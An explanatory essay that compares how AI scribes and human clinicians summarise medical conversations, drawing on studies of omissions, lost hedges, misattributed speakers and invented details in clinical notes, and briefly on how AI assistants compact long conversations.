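# Whose Account Survives When a Language Model Summarises a Conversation

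## How a conversation becomes a summary

A conversation summary is a short text that people use in place of a longer exchange. Meeting minutes are an example, as is the note a doctor writes after seeing a patient. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these summaries, and the writer had usually been in the room. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of them.

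Most readers of a summary never see the conversation behind it, so they learn what a speaker said only if the summary includes it. Speakers usually convey more than facts, so *account* here covers what a speaker says happened, what they make of it, how sure they are and what they want done. A summary can keep the first of these and lose the rest, and it can do this to one speaker while leaving another's account mostly intact.

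### Where these summaries turn up

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because researchers there have long compared what patients said with what went into the record. Many clinical notes, the written records of medical visits, follow a format called SOAP, named after its four parts. As *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines them, Subjective is what the patient reports, Objective is what the clinician observes or measures, Assessment is the clinician's interpretation of the patient's condition, and Plan covers treatment decisions and next steps. Only the Subjective part is reserved for the patient's account.

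People who rely on the written record of a clinical conversation can't use what it leaves out. The next clinician relies on the note, and its errors can affect billing and legal liability, according to Kuhn (2026) in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a clinician's review of how the software works. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* describes how, in England, the same conversation may also be used for letters to the patient, referrals and discharge letters.

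An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes it and drafts the note with a language model. The clinician is supposed to check the draft before signing. Survey estimates of how many doctors use scribes differ widely. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 UK general practitioners in September and October 2025 and found that 40% used one, on average in 60% of their consultations. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025 and found that 14% did. Use is very unlikely to have tripled in a month. One team recruited through a market research company and the other through an online network for doctors, and neither sample was random, so the true figure could lie between the two estimates or outside them.

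American surveys agree more closely. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of physicians use AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. Doximity, which runs a network for doctors, found 29% using scribes or similar voice tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. These figures are most of a year old and probably low.

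Debates and meetings differ because they have more speakers, who are often opponents. Someone who argued against a proposal for ten minutes may get one sentence in the summary, or nothing. People who were absent read the summary to find out who argued what, so if it leaves out a speaker, they don't learn that speaker's position.

The last setting is inside AI assistants. An assistant can take in only so much text at once, so when a long piece of work nears that limit, software can replace the earlier conversation with a shorter version, a process called compaction. *Compaction*, a documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes one method, in which a model summarises the history and the summary replaces it in what the model sees. If the user had asked the assistant midway through the job not to delete anything without confirmation,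 the model would see that request after compaction only if the summary included it.

### A patient, a tablet and a thirteen-word note

In a fictional consultation, a woman tells her clinician that she is dizzy. She suspects the new tablet but isn't sure, and she skips some doses because she fears falling. She cares for her husband. She would rather stop the tablet until they know the cause.

The clinician replies that the tablet or dehydration may be the cause. The clinic will test her blood. She should keep taking the tablet, and they will review in two weeks.

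An AI scribe drafts this summary: "Dizziness, attributed to new tablet. Non-adherent. Bloods requested. Continue, review in two weeks." ("Non-adherent" is medical shorthand for a patient who does not take a medicine as prescribed, and "bloods" are blood tests.)

The note is tidy, quick to read and invents no event. The patient is dizzy and does miss doses, and the clinician did order tests and tell her to continue. The note keeps all three of the clinician's instructions but only three of the patient's seven points: the dizziness, her suspicion of the tablet and the missed doses, which have become a label. A colleague who opens it in two weeks will not learn that she doubted her own explanation, why she missed the doses, or that she wanted to stop. The note also leaves out the clinician's mention of dehydration and the "may" in the clinician's comment about the tablet.

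### The steps, and what can go missing at each

Where there is audio, transcription is a separate stage, but the later steps mostly happen together. A language model writes by predicting a likely next piece of text, adding it, and predicting again. In a scribe, Kuhn explains, those predictions depend on the transcript and on instructions about the format of the note. The model selects, merges, rewords, attributes and orders material as it writes. It does not ordinarily produce a list of what it left out, which is part of why omissions are so hard to spot afterwards.

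In the first stage, transcription, a microphone turns sound into a signal, the device turns the signal into numbers, and speech recognition software turns the numbers into words. Several wordings often fit the same sounds, particularly when people talk fast or over each other, so the software selects one based on the sound and patterns from earlier data. Every later stage works only from that text. If a patient grips the desk as she stands up and nobody mentions it, the note cannot include it. Kuhn also cites work on home health visits in which speech recognition did worse for Black patients than for White ones, so some people's accounts are less accurate than others' before summarising begins.

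Doubt is especially likely to be lost at this stage because people often express it without words. *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a review of 27 papers on AI scribes by Lucas Seuren and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh. They found that transcripts leave out silence, which can be a sign of hesitation or discomfort, and that speech recognition systems often drop or garble "um" and "hmm", which also carry information about uncertainty. A transcript can therefore record a patient's doubt when she says "I'm not sure", but not when she only pauses for two seconds before saying "the tablet".

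The software also has to work out who is speaking. It groups stretches of speech by voice and then assigns each voice a role, such as clinician or patient. A mistake here can change the meaning even if every word is transcribed correctly. Kuhn's examples are a clinician's question recorded as the patient's statement, and a relative's illness recorded as the patient's own. In the dizziness consultation, attributing "continue the tablet" to the patient would suggest that she wants to keep taking it, when she wants to stop. A typed conversation avoids these problems because it already contains the words and the speakers' names.

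The next step is selection, which removes most of the material. Hossain and colleagues studied 45 rehabilitation sessions and the notes therapists wrote about them. The sessions averaged 2,189 words and the notes 163, or about one word for every thirteen spoken. Compression varies a lot, and in a public set of simulated doctor's visits the ratio was closer to one word for every two and a half. Humans wrote these notes, so heavy selection is not unique to machines.

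Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had the model Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, then asked trained annotators to mark the errors. About 30% of the summaries left out at least one whole turn, meaning one speaker's uninterrupted contribution, even though the conversations had only 4 to 20 turns each. The missing turns came most often from the middle of the conversation. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and newer models may well do better, so the pattern matters more here than the rate. If a patient opens with a symptom and gives her reasons partway through, a summary with this pattern is more likely to omit the reasons than the symptom.

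The model then combines the selected remarks into shared sentences. Ramnath and colleagues point out that speakers scatter a topic across several turns while a summary gathers it together, and remarks can be combined wrongly in the process. "Attributed to new tablet" merges the patient's suspicion of the tablet and the clinician's opinion of it into one claim, although they made these remarks separately and on different grounds. The patient had noticed how she felt, while the clinician was presumably thinking about what the drug can do.

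That same phrase shows how rewording can remove uncertainty. "Suspects", "not sure" and "may be" are hedges, words that show a speaker is not fully sure, and none of them appears in the note. Kuhn lists overstated certainty among the faults that arise when the model drafts the note, and Ramnath and colleagues count exaggeration, along with questions rewritten as statements, as a change of meaning. Rewording also replaces descriptions with categories. "Skips some doses because she fears falling" describes a decision and the reason for it, while "non-adherent" would fit her equally well if she had forgotten.

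Attribution means showing whose claim something is. Speakers in a conversation do this by saying "I", but a summary is in the third person and needs an attribution marker, wording such as "the patient reports" that ties a statement to its source. Without one, the summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. Ramnath and colleagues call this viewpoint distortion and found it in about 21% of their summaries. They treat it as a matter of degree, harmless in casual talk but a problem when the stakes are high, as in a bank's conversation with a client. In the dizziness note, "attributed" is only a partial marker. It shows that somebody made the connection but not who, and most readers will probably assume it was the clinician.

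A SOAP note is organised by section rather than by time, so a reply can end up far from what it replied to. In the consultation, the clinician said "continue" in answer to the patient's request to stop. In the note, the word comes after "Non-adherent" and looks like a correction of her bad habits. The note keeps the clinician's exact word but leaves out the disagreement it belonged to. The SOAP format may make such a disagreement hard to record anyway, because it has one place for what the patient reports and another for what happens next, and a patient's objection to what happens next does not fit comfortably in either.

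### True and still incomplete

Some errors in summaries are plain falsehoods. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They clearly decided to stop it, but the AI scribe's note included "Continue tacrolimus." This is a commission error, something a summary adds or alters without support in the conversation. Anyone with the transcript could quickly prove it wrong.

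The dizziness note is harder to fault. One can object to "attributed", which is firmer than anything either speaker said, but the omissions are more serious. The note leaves out her fear, her husband and her wish to stop, all of which were established in the conversation. Checking each phrase of the note against the transcript won't reveal these omissions, because that check covers only what the note includes. To find them, you have to go through the conversation and look for each point in the note, then decide which of the missing points matter.

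Omissions from a summary can't all count as errors. Ramnath and colleagues tried the strictest possible standard, under which any missing detail is an error, and 73% of their summaries failed it. They call that standard extremely harsh. A softer standard would require only the necessary details, but they write that what is necessary is "entirely user-dependent".

The dizziness note has several readers, and they need different things from it. Someone coding the visit for billing mostly needs the complaint and the tests, and the note serves them well. The clinician at the two-week review needs to know that the patient may have stopped taking the tablet. Otherwise, if the dizziness has gone, they could assume it went away while she was still taking the tablet and rule the drug out as the cause. The patient has an interest too, because she objected and the note reads as if she hadn't. The transcript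 gives no basis for ranking these needs. Deciding who the note is for is a value judgement about whose interests it should serve. Once that is decided, many of the remaining questions are factual, such as whether clinicians who know her reason make better decisions than those who don't.

Clinicians' notes are selective too, as Hossain and colleagues stress. A test that treats them as complete can mark a draft down for including something true that the clinician chose not to record. Software designed only to match what a good clinician would write would therefore reproduce the clinician's priorities, which may not be the patient's.

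Keeping everything doesn't solve the problem either. Kuhn cites studies in which doctors complained about the length of AI drafts and the editing they needed, and a reader in a hurry can miss an objection on page two. But a summary can sometimes record an objection in as few as six words, as in "Prefers to stop until cause known."

Often somebody has chosen what the summary will keep before the conversation starts, by writing a template or a prompt. The Edinburgh reviewers, as Medical Economics reports, found that notes leave out the patient's narrative, values and concerns. They suspect that many scribes reflect assumptions from American medicine, where documentation has to satisfy insurers. Their analysis of the risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, so this is more informed suspicion than measurement. In compaction, the default prompt that UK AISI documents tells the model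 to record the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. Developers can add instructions, and the example given is to focus on code snippets and technical decisions. A user's misgivings about the task would have to be recorded under "context to preserve".

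## What clinicians' notes keep of the patient's story

Doctors wrote notes like the one about the dizzy woman long before software drafted them, and for more than forty years researchers have studied how doctors rework what patients tell them. Anyone judging an AI scribe needs those results for comparison, because even if the scribe leaves out a third of what matters, the doctor might have left out more.

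### The voice of medicine and the voice of the lifeworld

In *The Discourse of Medicine* (1984), the American social psychologist Elliot Mishler analysed a series of medical interviews and described two "voices", which are ways of making sense of what is going on rather than people. A systematic review, *Clinical communication in inflammatory bowel disease*, quotes him as defining the voice of medicine as "the technical-scientific assumptions of medicine" and the voice of the lifeworld as "the natural attitude of everyday life".

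*Building a history rather than taking one*, an article on medical interviewing, includes a monologue by a 50-year-old man who doesn't usually go to doctors. He has a mild cough and isn't bringing up blood. But his best friend Sam, who worked with him at the docks, had a cough just like it when a scan found lung cancer, and Sam died five years ago. A doctor could accurately write "Cough, no blood, history of smoking", but the note would leave out Sam, who is the reason the cough worries the patient.

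The two voices can overlap. Dock work exposed many people to asbestos, which causes lung cancer, so the death of this man's workmate Sam is part of his everyday life and also a clue that a chest doctor would want.

Mishler thought that the two voices conflict and that this fragments patients' accounts. Barry, Stevenson and colleagues, in *Giving voice to the lifeworld*, used general practice consultations to examine his further premise that this fragmentation makes care less humane and less effective. *Listen to the outpatient*, a study of medical students, lists the four patterns of communication Barry described as Strictly Medicine, Mutual Lifeworld, Lifeworld Ignored and Lifeworld Blocked. The Mutual Lifeworld pattern means that some doctors do take up the patient's everyday terms, so medicine doesn't have to fragment a patient's account, even if it often does.

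*'Is it in your basic personality?'*, a study of psychiatric interviews for diagnosing personality disorders, uses Mishler's theory to describe how clinicians turn what patients say about particular situations into general traits. The label "non-adherent" in the dizzy woman's note is a similar generalisation.

Twenty years after his book, Mishler argued in *Patient stories, narratives of resistance and the ethics of humane care* (2005) that a narrow framing of the problem had led to the neglect of "narratives of resistance", his term for accounts of illness and treatment grounded in patients' social lives. The dizzy woman's explanation of her missed doses is probably one such narrative.

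### Restating what somebody said

Mishler's voices describe what changes, and conversation analysis helps show how. Researchers in this branch of sociology record talk and study it turn by turn. In 1979 two of them, John Heritage and Rod Watson, described "formulations", turns in which one person sums up what another has just said or draws out what it implies. The encyclopedia entry *Formulation* (Kurhila and Radice, 2023) lists the three features that Heritage and Watson identified: the speaker deletes some of the earlier talk, selects some of it and transforms what is left.

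Their example comes from an interview with a woman who had won a "Slimmer of the Year" title. She talked about a shell that had protected her, about looking "a matronly fifty" at college, and about a weekend alone when she almost jumped in the river. The interviewer replied that she had been ready to commit suicide because she was "a big fatty", which reduced her story to one moment and described it much more bluntly. She said yes, but then gave her reason as having nothing to look forward to, which isn't quite the reason the interviewer had given. Anyone who wrote down only the interviewer's sentence and her "yes" would have recorded the wrong explanation with her apparent agreement.

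People tend to agree with formulations, which are summaries of what they have said. Roca-Cuberes (2014), in *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions*, explains that a flat "no" suggests the other person wasn't listening or didn't understand. His example is a psychiatric interview recorded in a Spanish hospital in 1999. The patient had talked at length about her shop, which she called "my business", and about being an artist whose art was selling. The psychiatrist summed up, "So you worked as a shop assistant basically", and the patient said "Yes yes". The psychiatrist added that her husband had worked as a designer, though the patient had called him a jeweller. In Roca-Cuberes's reading, the exchange demoted her and promoted her husband, which recast her marital troubles as subordination to him. This is one reading of one extract, chosen to illustrate the practice rather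 than to show how common it is. A note based on the psychiatrist's summary would leave out the woman's own description of her work.

Roca-Cuberes compares the patient with a Spanish opposition leader who gave way less easily in a television interview. When the journalist suggested that the armed group ETA would not have declared a truce under his policy, he replied, "Bah we do not know that", and then again refused to accept the point. He was used to interviews and lost nothing by contradicting the journalist, whereas a psychiatric patient talking to the person assessing her is in a much weaker position.

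Heritage and Watson also thought that formulations help settle which parts of a conversation are worth preserving and reporting. A clinical note is much like a formulation, since its writer also deletes, selects and transforms. The big difference is that a spoken formulation gives the other person a turn to object, while a note the doctor writes after the patient has left does not.

### From a story to a list of findings

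In *Narrative constructs in modern clinical case reporting*, Hurwitz (2017) follows one patient's words through a published case report. The patient, a 39-year-old community nurse, woke with a headache, and her vision "flipped 180°" so that everything looked upside down. She crawled back to bed, and six hours later she could see normally. Two days later, her colleagues rang the hospital because she seemed subdued and couldn't remember her address, though she didn't see what they were worried about.

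Later in the report, the flipped vision becomes "180° reversal of vertical vision metamorphopsia". A scan shows damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and the doctors find an abnormal connection between two chambers of her heart after an ultrasound. They infer that a clot formed there and travelled to her brain. Hurwitz observes that the nurse's voice is clear at the start but fades as the technical description takes over, as does her disagreement with her colleagues.

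Part of her story was lost when "flipped" became a clot, but the diagnosis gave her doctors something they could treat. Nine months after her admission she was back at work and had had no recurrence.

Case reports are still stories, written with hindsight for other doctors, and they tend to include some suspense. Hurwitz says ordinary clinical records are more like a list of events and findings in sequence. If the nurse's history were cut down to such a list, it might read: "Headache. Transient inversion of vision, 6 hours. Similar episode 12 years ago. Memory loss." Each item is correct, but the words that connected them are gone. A list has no natural place for "because", "so" or "even though", which patients use to explain themselves.

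The list also leaves out that she went on with her weekend and then went to work as if nothing had happened. This detail supported the diagnosis, because earlier reports of similar strokes had described patients behaving in a "robot-like" way, but it looks like background that a busy writer would cut first. The writer of a note often has to choose what to include before anyone knows which details will be relevant.

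Young doctors learn this kind of cutting on the job. Witman (2013), in *What do we transfer in case discussions?*, describes hospital meetings where residents, doctors training in a specialty, present patients to their seniors. The resident has to leave out side issues and unnecessary details, and one who rambles may hear "In one sentence please?" Seniors also point out omissions by asking questions. Witman's examples of these questions concern rectal bleeding, family history and signs of liver disease. None concerns what the patient was afraid of, so a resident who leaves that out may never learn that it was an omission.

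### Forty-nine visits and their notes

None of this measures how often notes lose part of a patient's account, which requires recording visits and comparing the recordings with the notes. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* for 49 visits to 11 clinicians at primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The clinics used no scribes of any kind, so clinicians wrote their own notes, sometimes with templates that insert stock text or lists from the patient's record.

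Two reviewers independently compared each transcript with its note, and a third settled disagreements. They sorted issues by who raised them first and by whether they were biomedical or psychosocial. For example, if a patient was the first to mention not having enough food, the reviewers counted it as a psychosocial issue raised by the patient.

| Number of notes, out of 49 | Clinician raised the issue | Patient raised the issue |
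|---|---|---|
| Note included psychosocial matters | 45 (92%) | 22 (45%) |
| Note included biomedical matters | 24 (49%) | 15 (31%) |
| Note was accurate on the issues | 21 (43%) | 31 (63%) |

Clinicians' notes were more likely to include a topic if the clinician had raised it, whether it was biomedical or psychosocial. Psychosocial topics were also more likely to be included than biomedical ones, whoever raised them. A quick reading of Mishler would suggest the opposite, since it implies that clinicians simply prefer medicine to everyday life. On these figures, the patient's disadvantage has at least as much to do with who raised the topic as with what the topic was.

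Notes were, however, more often accurate about issues that patients had raised. The scoring may partly explain this. Reviewers could mark a problem against accuracy or thoroughness but not both, so an issue left out of the note counted only against thoroughness. Templates may also have contributed, since stock text about an examination would tend to make notes less accurate about the clinician's part of the visit. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers could not verify from the transcript, and Weiner and colleagues think templates were probably one reason.

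The 92% and 45% are percentages of notes, not of issues. Weiner and colleagues conclude that fewer than half of the issues patients raised got into the notes, but they also describe a note as lacking thoroughness if it omitted "one or more aspects of the encounter". If reviewers applied that rule here, a note that recorded four of a patient's five issues would have failed, and notes would have been more likely to fail when patients raised more issues.

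A second difficulty is that every percentage is out of all 49 visits, and the paper doesn't explain how reviewers counted visits in which no such issue came up. Taken literally, "92% when the clinician raised it" and the matching figure for patients require both clinicians and patients to have raised a psychosocial issue in every visit, which is possible but seems unlikely. If patients raised one in only 25 visits and the reviewers marked the other 24 as "not included", the notes would have covered 22 of 25, or 88%, and most of the gap would disappear. If clinicians raised one in only 8 visits and the reviewers counted the other 41 as included because nothing was missing, the notes would have covered only 4 of those 8, or 50%.

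The sample is also small, and 45 of the 49 patients were men. Weiner and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, and since each clinician contributed several visits, one or two clinicians with odd habits could skew the results. The size of the gap could easily be wrong, but its direction is believable, partly because it appears for both kinds of issue.

Reviewers also scored the notes from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Comprehensibility and succinctness both averaged 4.5, while thoroughness had the lowest average, 3.7.

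### Other human baselines

Clinicians who know they are being recorded may write better notes than usual. Saul Weiner, who was not on the Veterans Affairs team, and four colleagues avoided this problem in a study published in 2020. Eight trained actors, each playing one of four cases, visited 36 physicians unannounced and secretly recorded the visits. Across 105 visits, the researchers counted 455 findings that the physicians had failed to document and 181 that they had documented falsely, an average of more than four omissions and nearly two false entries per visit. Because the actors followed a script, the study is good evidence about how physicians record a case but weaker evidence about what happens to a real patient's worries and digressions.

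Notes from hospital ward rounds also have more omissions than errors. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 bedside encounters on surgical wards at two hospitals, where an intern usually writes the note while a senior doctor leads. Clinicians rated the importance of each point discussed. Of the 1,230 "major" points, whose absence from the note could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge, 28.3% were missing and 4.1% were wrong. In one error, a patient said "I still feel nauseous", but her note read "Denies nausea or vomiting" and "Feeling well in herself".

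That study's example of a "minor" point is talk about how the team reached a decision, as opposed to the decision itself. A note could therefore leave out every reason and still score perfectly on major points. That may be sensible for the surgeons' purposes, but a researcher who used the scale to judge whether a note keeps a patient's account would miss much of what an account includes.

Emergency department notes show a different fault, which is that they document questions and examinations that observers cannot confirm. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers shadowed nine resident physicians through 180 visits. The study covered the physical examination and the "review of systems", which is a set of questions about symptoms in each part of the body. The typical note covered 14 body systems,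 while the typical recording supported five. Observers could confirm 38.5% of the systems that physicians had documented as reviewed and 53.2% of the examinations they could check.

Much of that came from a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that sentence, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems reviewed. Either way, the finding matters for the patient's account because a negative review of systems is supposed to record what the patient reported. If nobody asked about her hearing or her joints, the note contains answers she never gave, even if it also leaves out half of what she said.

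Notes also leave out some of what clinicians say. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a comparison of records with audio recordings. The records captured 31% of advice on stopping smoking and 29% of counselling about alcohol, but 83% of blood pressure measurements. They almost never contained smoking or alcohol counselling that hadn't taken place. Blood pressure is a number with its own field in the record, whereas spoken content seems to get lost whether it comes from the patient or the clinician.

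The share of information missing from clinicians' notes ranges from about 17% for blood pressure to about 70% for counselling, so these results don't give a single human error rate to compare an AI scribe against. The share depends on what the researchers listed, who decided what was important and whether one mistake was enough to fail the whole note. A claim that a scribe omits less than doctors do is useful only if both wrote up the same conversations and the same people scored their notes against the same list.

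### Why clinicians leave things out

Weiner and colleagues suggest several reasons for the omissions they found. Clinicians may not have recognised the problem, particularly if the patient only hinted at it, or may have forgotten it by the time they wrote the note. They may also have thought it was already dealt with, or put other clinical issues first. If the problem was psychosocial, they may have felt unequipped to handle it or thought it was somebody else's job. These explanations are plausible, but nobody asked the 11 clinicians, who may not have known that anything was missing.

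Forgetting is the easiest explanation to test, at least roughly. Weiner and colleagues compared how reliably each clinician finished notes within 24 hours with the quality of that clinician's notes, and found no clear pattern. The study included only 11 clinicians and did not measure the delay for any particular note, so this is very weak evidence against forgetting. The ward rounds are more informative, because an intern who is there to take notes has much less time to forget, yet more than a quarter of the major points still went missing. Forgetting could also explain some of the gap between patients and clinicians, if people remember the questions they asked better than the remarks they happened to hear.

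Many clinicians would probably say that they leave out what isn't relevant, and the evidence partly supports them. On the ward rounds, interns omitted 40.6% of minor points and 28.3% of major ones, so importance did guide them, though not nearly enough. Berdahl and colleagues found that physicians also padded their notes more in areas less relevant to the complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not substantiate 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat.

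Neither study can test relevance as the patient sees it, because clinicians did the rating in one and the recorded reason for the visit set the standard in the other. Clinicians also disagree among themselves. *Perceptions of the medical relevance of patients' stories*, a study of 18 Norwegian general practitioners who supervise others, found that their views on patients' stories of painful life experiences ranged from complete confidence in working with them to deep ambivalence. The study is about consultations rather than notes, but a doctor who doubts that such a story belongs in the consultation is unlikely to write it down.

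Treloar and colleagues found that interns' accuracy did not depend on how long they had been in the job, but it varied widely between individuals, from 35.5% of major points right to 88.9%. This is some evidence that omission isn't mostly a matter of inexperience. However, all the interns were in their first year, so the result can't show how years of presenting cases to senior doctors affect a clinician's notes.

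People usually blame padding on money and paperwork. US rules have tied payment to documentation since 1995, as Berdahl and colleagues point out, and electronic records make it easy to insert text that nobody has checked. Their study had no comparison group free of those rules, so it can't show how much of the padding the rules cause. Having a human scribe do the typing seemed to make little difference. The recordings supported 36.7% of the documented review of systems when a scribe assisted and 40.1% when none did. This comparison is rough, because every visit with a scribe took place at one hospital and all but two of the visits without one took place at the other.

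It would be most useful to test whether the clinician never took in what the patient said or heard it and chose not to write it down. The transcript and note look the same in both cases. Weiner and colleagues propose that, before the visit ends, the clinician tell the patient what they have understood the patient to be saying. This formulation, which the patient can correct on the spot, is meant as a remedy, but it would also help to distinguish the two cases. If the clinician leaves out a worry, they probably missed it or didn't think it worth repeating, and the patient can bring it up again. If the clinician says it aloud and it still doesn't reach the note, mishearing doesn't explain the omission.

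## What AI scribes keep and leave out

AI scribes leave things out of their notes, even though they draft from a transcript of the whole visit and don't have to rely on memory or type while the patient is talking. Studies disagree about how much is left out, largely because they count omissions in different ways.

### Doctors checking their own drafts

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians reviewed 356 of them. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the reviewed drafts accidentally omitted something. Hallucinations, meaning details that nobody had mentioned, appeared in 11.5% of the drafts, and 9.3% misstated something from the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. Some drafts could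 have more than one kind of error.

Physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Taylor and colleagues describe the 94.7% of notes with no error rated 4 or 5 as free of significant errors. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but a smaller share of them were rated 4 or 5 (7 of 64 omissions, compared with 9 of 41 hallucinations). In one serious omission, the draft left out what a patient had said about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

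The survey asked whether the draft omitted information "that you would have included in the note", which makes the doctor's habits the standard. If the dizzy woman's doctor would never have written down her fear of falling, leaving it out would not have counted as an omission. The 18% therefore excludes any omission that the doctor would have made too.

Physicians gave low scores for concern to mistakes about who said what. One gave a 1 when the scribe attributed the clinician's comment about side effects to the patient. Another gave a 0, which means no concern in the results table, when a clinician's statement about a dose was attributed to the parent. But a later doctor who reads that a patient complained of side effects might stop a drug that suits her.

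Even by the doctors' own standard, the true rate of omissions was probably above 18%, because they relied on their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, and as volunteers they may have been well disposed towards the software. But developers have had two years to improve it since.

### A census of three products

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked scribes' draft notes against transcripts. The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. UK clinicians and actors had recorded 57 of the consultations, 45 came from a collection of American outpatient encounters, and the team wrote the other 40. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation of AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in finding that scribes need evaluating. However, none of the three scribes is theirs,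 and they have published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the work.

Language models did nearly all the checking. One model searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, then discarded those it rated unimportant, leaving 5,898. A panel of two models reviewed these, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 candidates, which came to roughly 265 separate errors after repeats were removed, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

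The scribes had no patient records, which in a clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. The rate falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded.

Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note has a physical examination section that describes the rash. The scribe had recorded the patient's description as the clinician's observation, which gives it more authority and hides its source. Fox and colleagues found this in ten consultations, but they don't know how many of the others were calls, so they give no rate.

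Some errors reversed the patient's account. One patient reported inflamed knees and the clinician found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. Other errors filled in missing information. When a patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. This mattered because the patient had chest pain, and doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack.

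Scribes also recorded suggestions as decisions. When a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, the note listed both as prescribed. Another clinician proposed a thumb spica splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as provided.

A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings from a random sample, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians upheld all 13. Either the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with anything somebody has flagged, and this check can't show which.

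### Why the error rates disagree

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the reviewer affects the result. They took 115 of the notes, containing 1,295 candidate errors, and compared which errors different reviewers upheld.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
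| Both models, with a third for splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model | Keep if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row covers the same notes. The stricter model flagged errors in about a quarter of them with one instruction and in nearly all of them with another. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a vendor's error rate without knowing the instructions used to measure it.

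Omissions are the most common type of error in most published audits, according to figures collected by Fox and colleagues. Biro and colleagues tested two products and found that omissions made up 54% of one's errors and 83% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues found that omissions made up 76.3% of errors across five platforms. Kernberg and colleagues, who gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a scribe, found 86.3%.

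Omissions outnumber false additions partly because a summary drops most of a conversation, so there are more chances to leave out something important than to add something false. The method of counting also matters, because Kernberg's reviewers started from a list of the elements each note should contain and counted anything missing as an error.

Omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in the census, even though its models flagged more suspected omissions than any other specific kind of error. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reader can tell from the transcript whether a statement is fabricated, but not whether a missing fact belonged in the note.

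Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. In 26 cases the panel had treated the fact as immaterial or unnecessary in that kind of note, and in 10 the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A panel like this could easily dismiss the omission of the dizzy woman's husband as immaterial. Models that grade notes also tend to miss omissions, so a low count from an automated checker is weak evidence that little was left out.

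Studies also use different denominators. Asgari and colleagues, whom Fox and colleagues cite, had doctors annotate notes sentence by sentence and found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. At that rate, a conversation of 200 sentences would have about seven with something missing, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 18% of notes that had an omission at Davis. The census also counted notes and got a similar result, 15.4%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because one figure comes from doctors' recollections and the other from models reading transcripts.

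### Scribes against human note-takers

Neither study had human notes on the same visits, so they can't show whether scribes do worse than people. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published that comparison in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Human notes scored higher in all five cases, and thoroughness was one of the scribes' weak points.

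The recordings were demanding. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both people wore masks. The clinicians had an easier job than usual because they could write from a recording without having to treat anybody, so their notes were probably better than those they would write on a busy afternoon.

Raters used a version of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire about the quality of clinical notes, and it may not be very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 220 emergency department notes each got two ratings, and the correlation between raters was only 0.07, close to no agreement. Having thirty raters should reduce some of that noise.

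*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, used the PDQI-9 on 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments and got the opposite result. AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6. On thoroughness, which is partly judged by whether the note documents "all of the issues of importance to the patient", AI notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 and clinicians' notes 3.94. The thoroughness item is unusually close to a measure of the patient's account, but 18 pairs is a very small sample.

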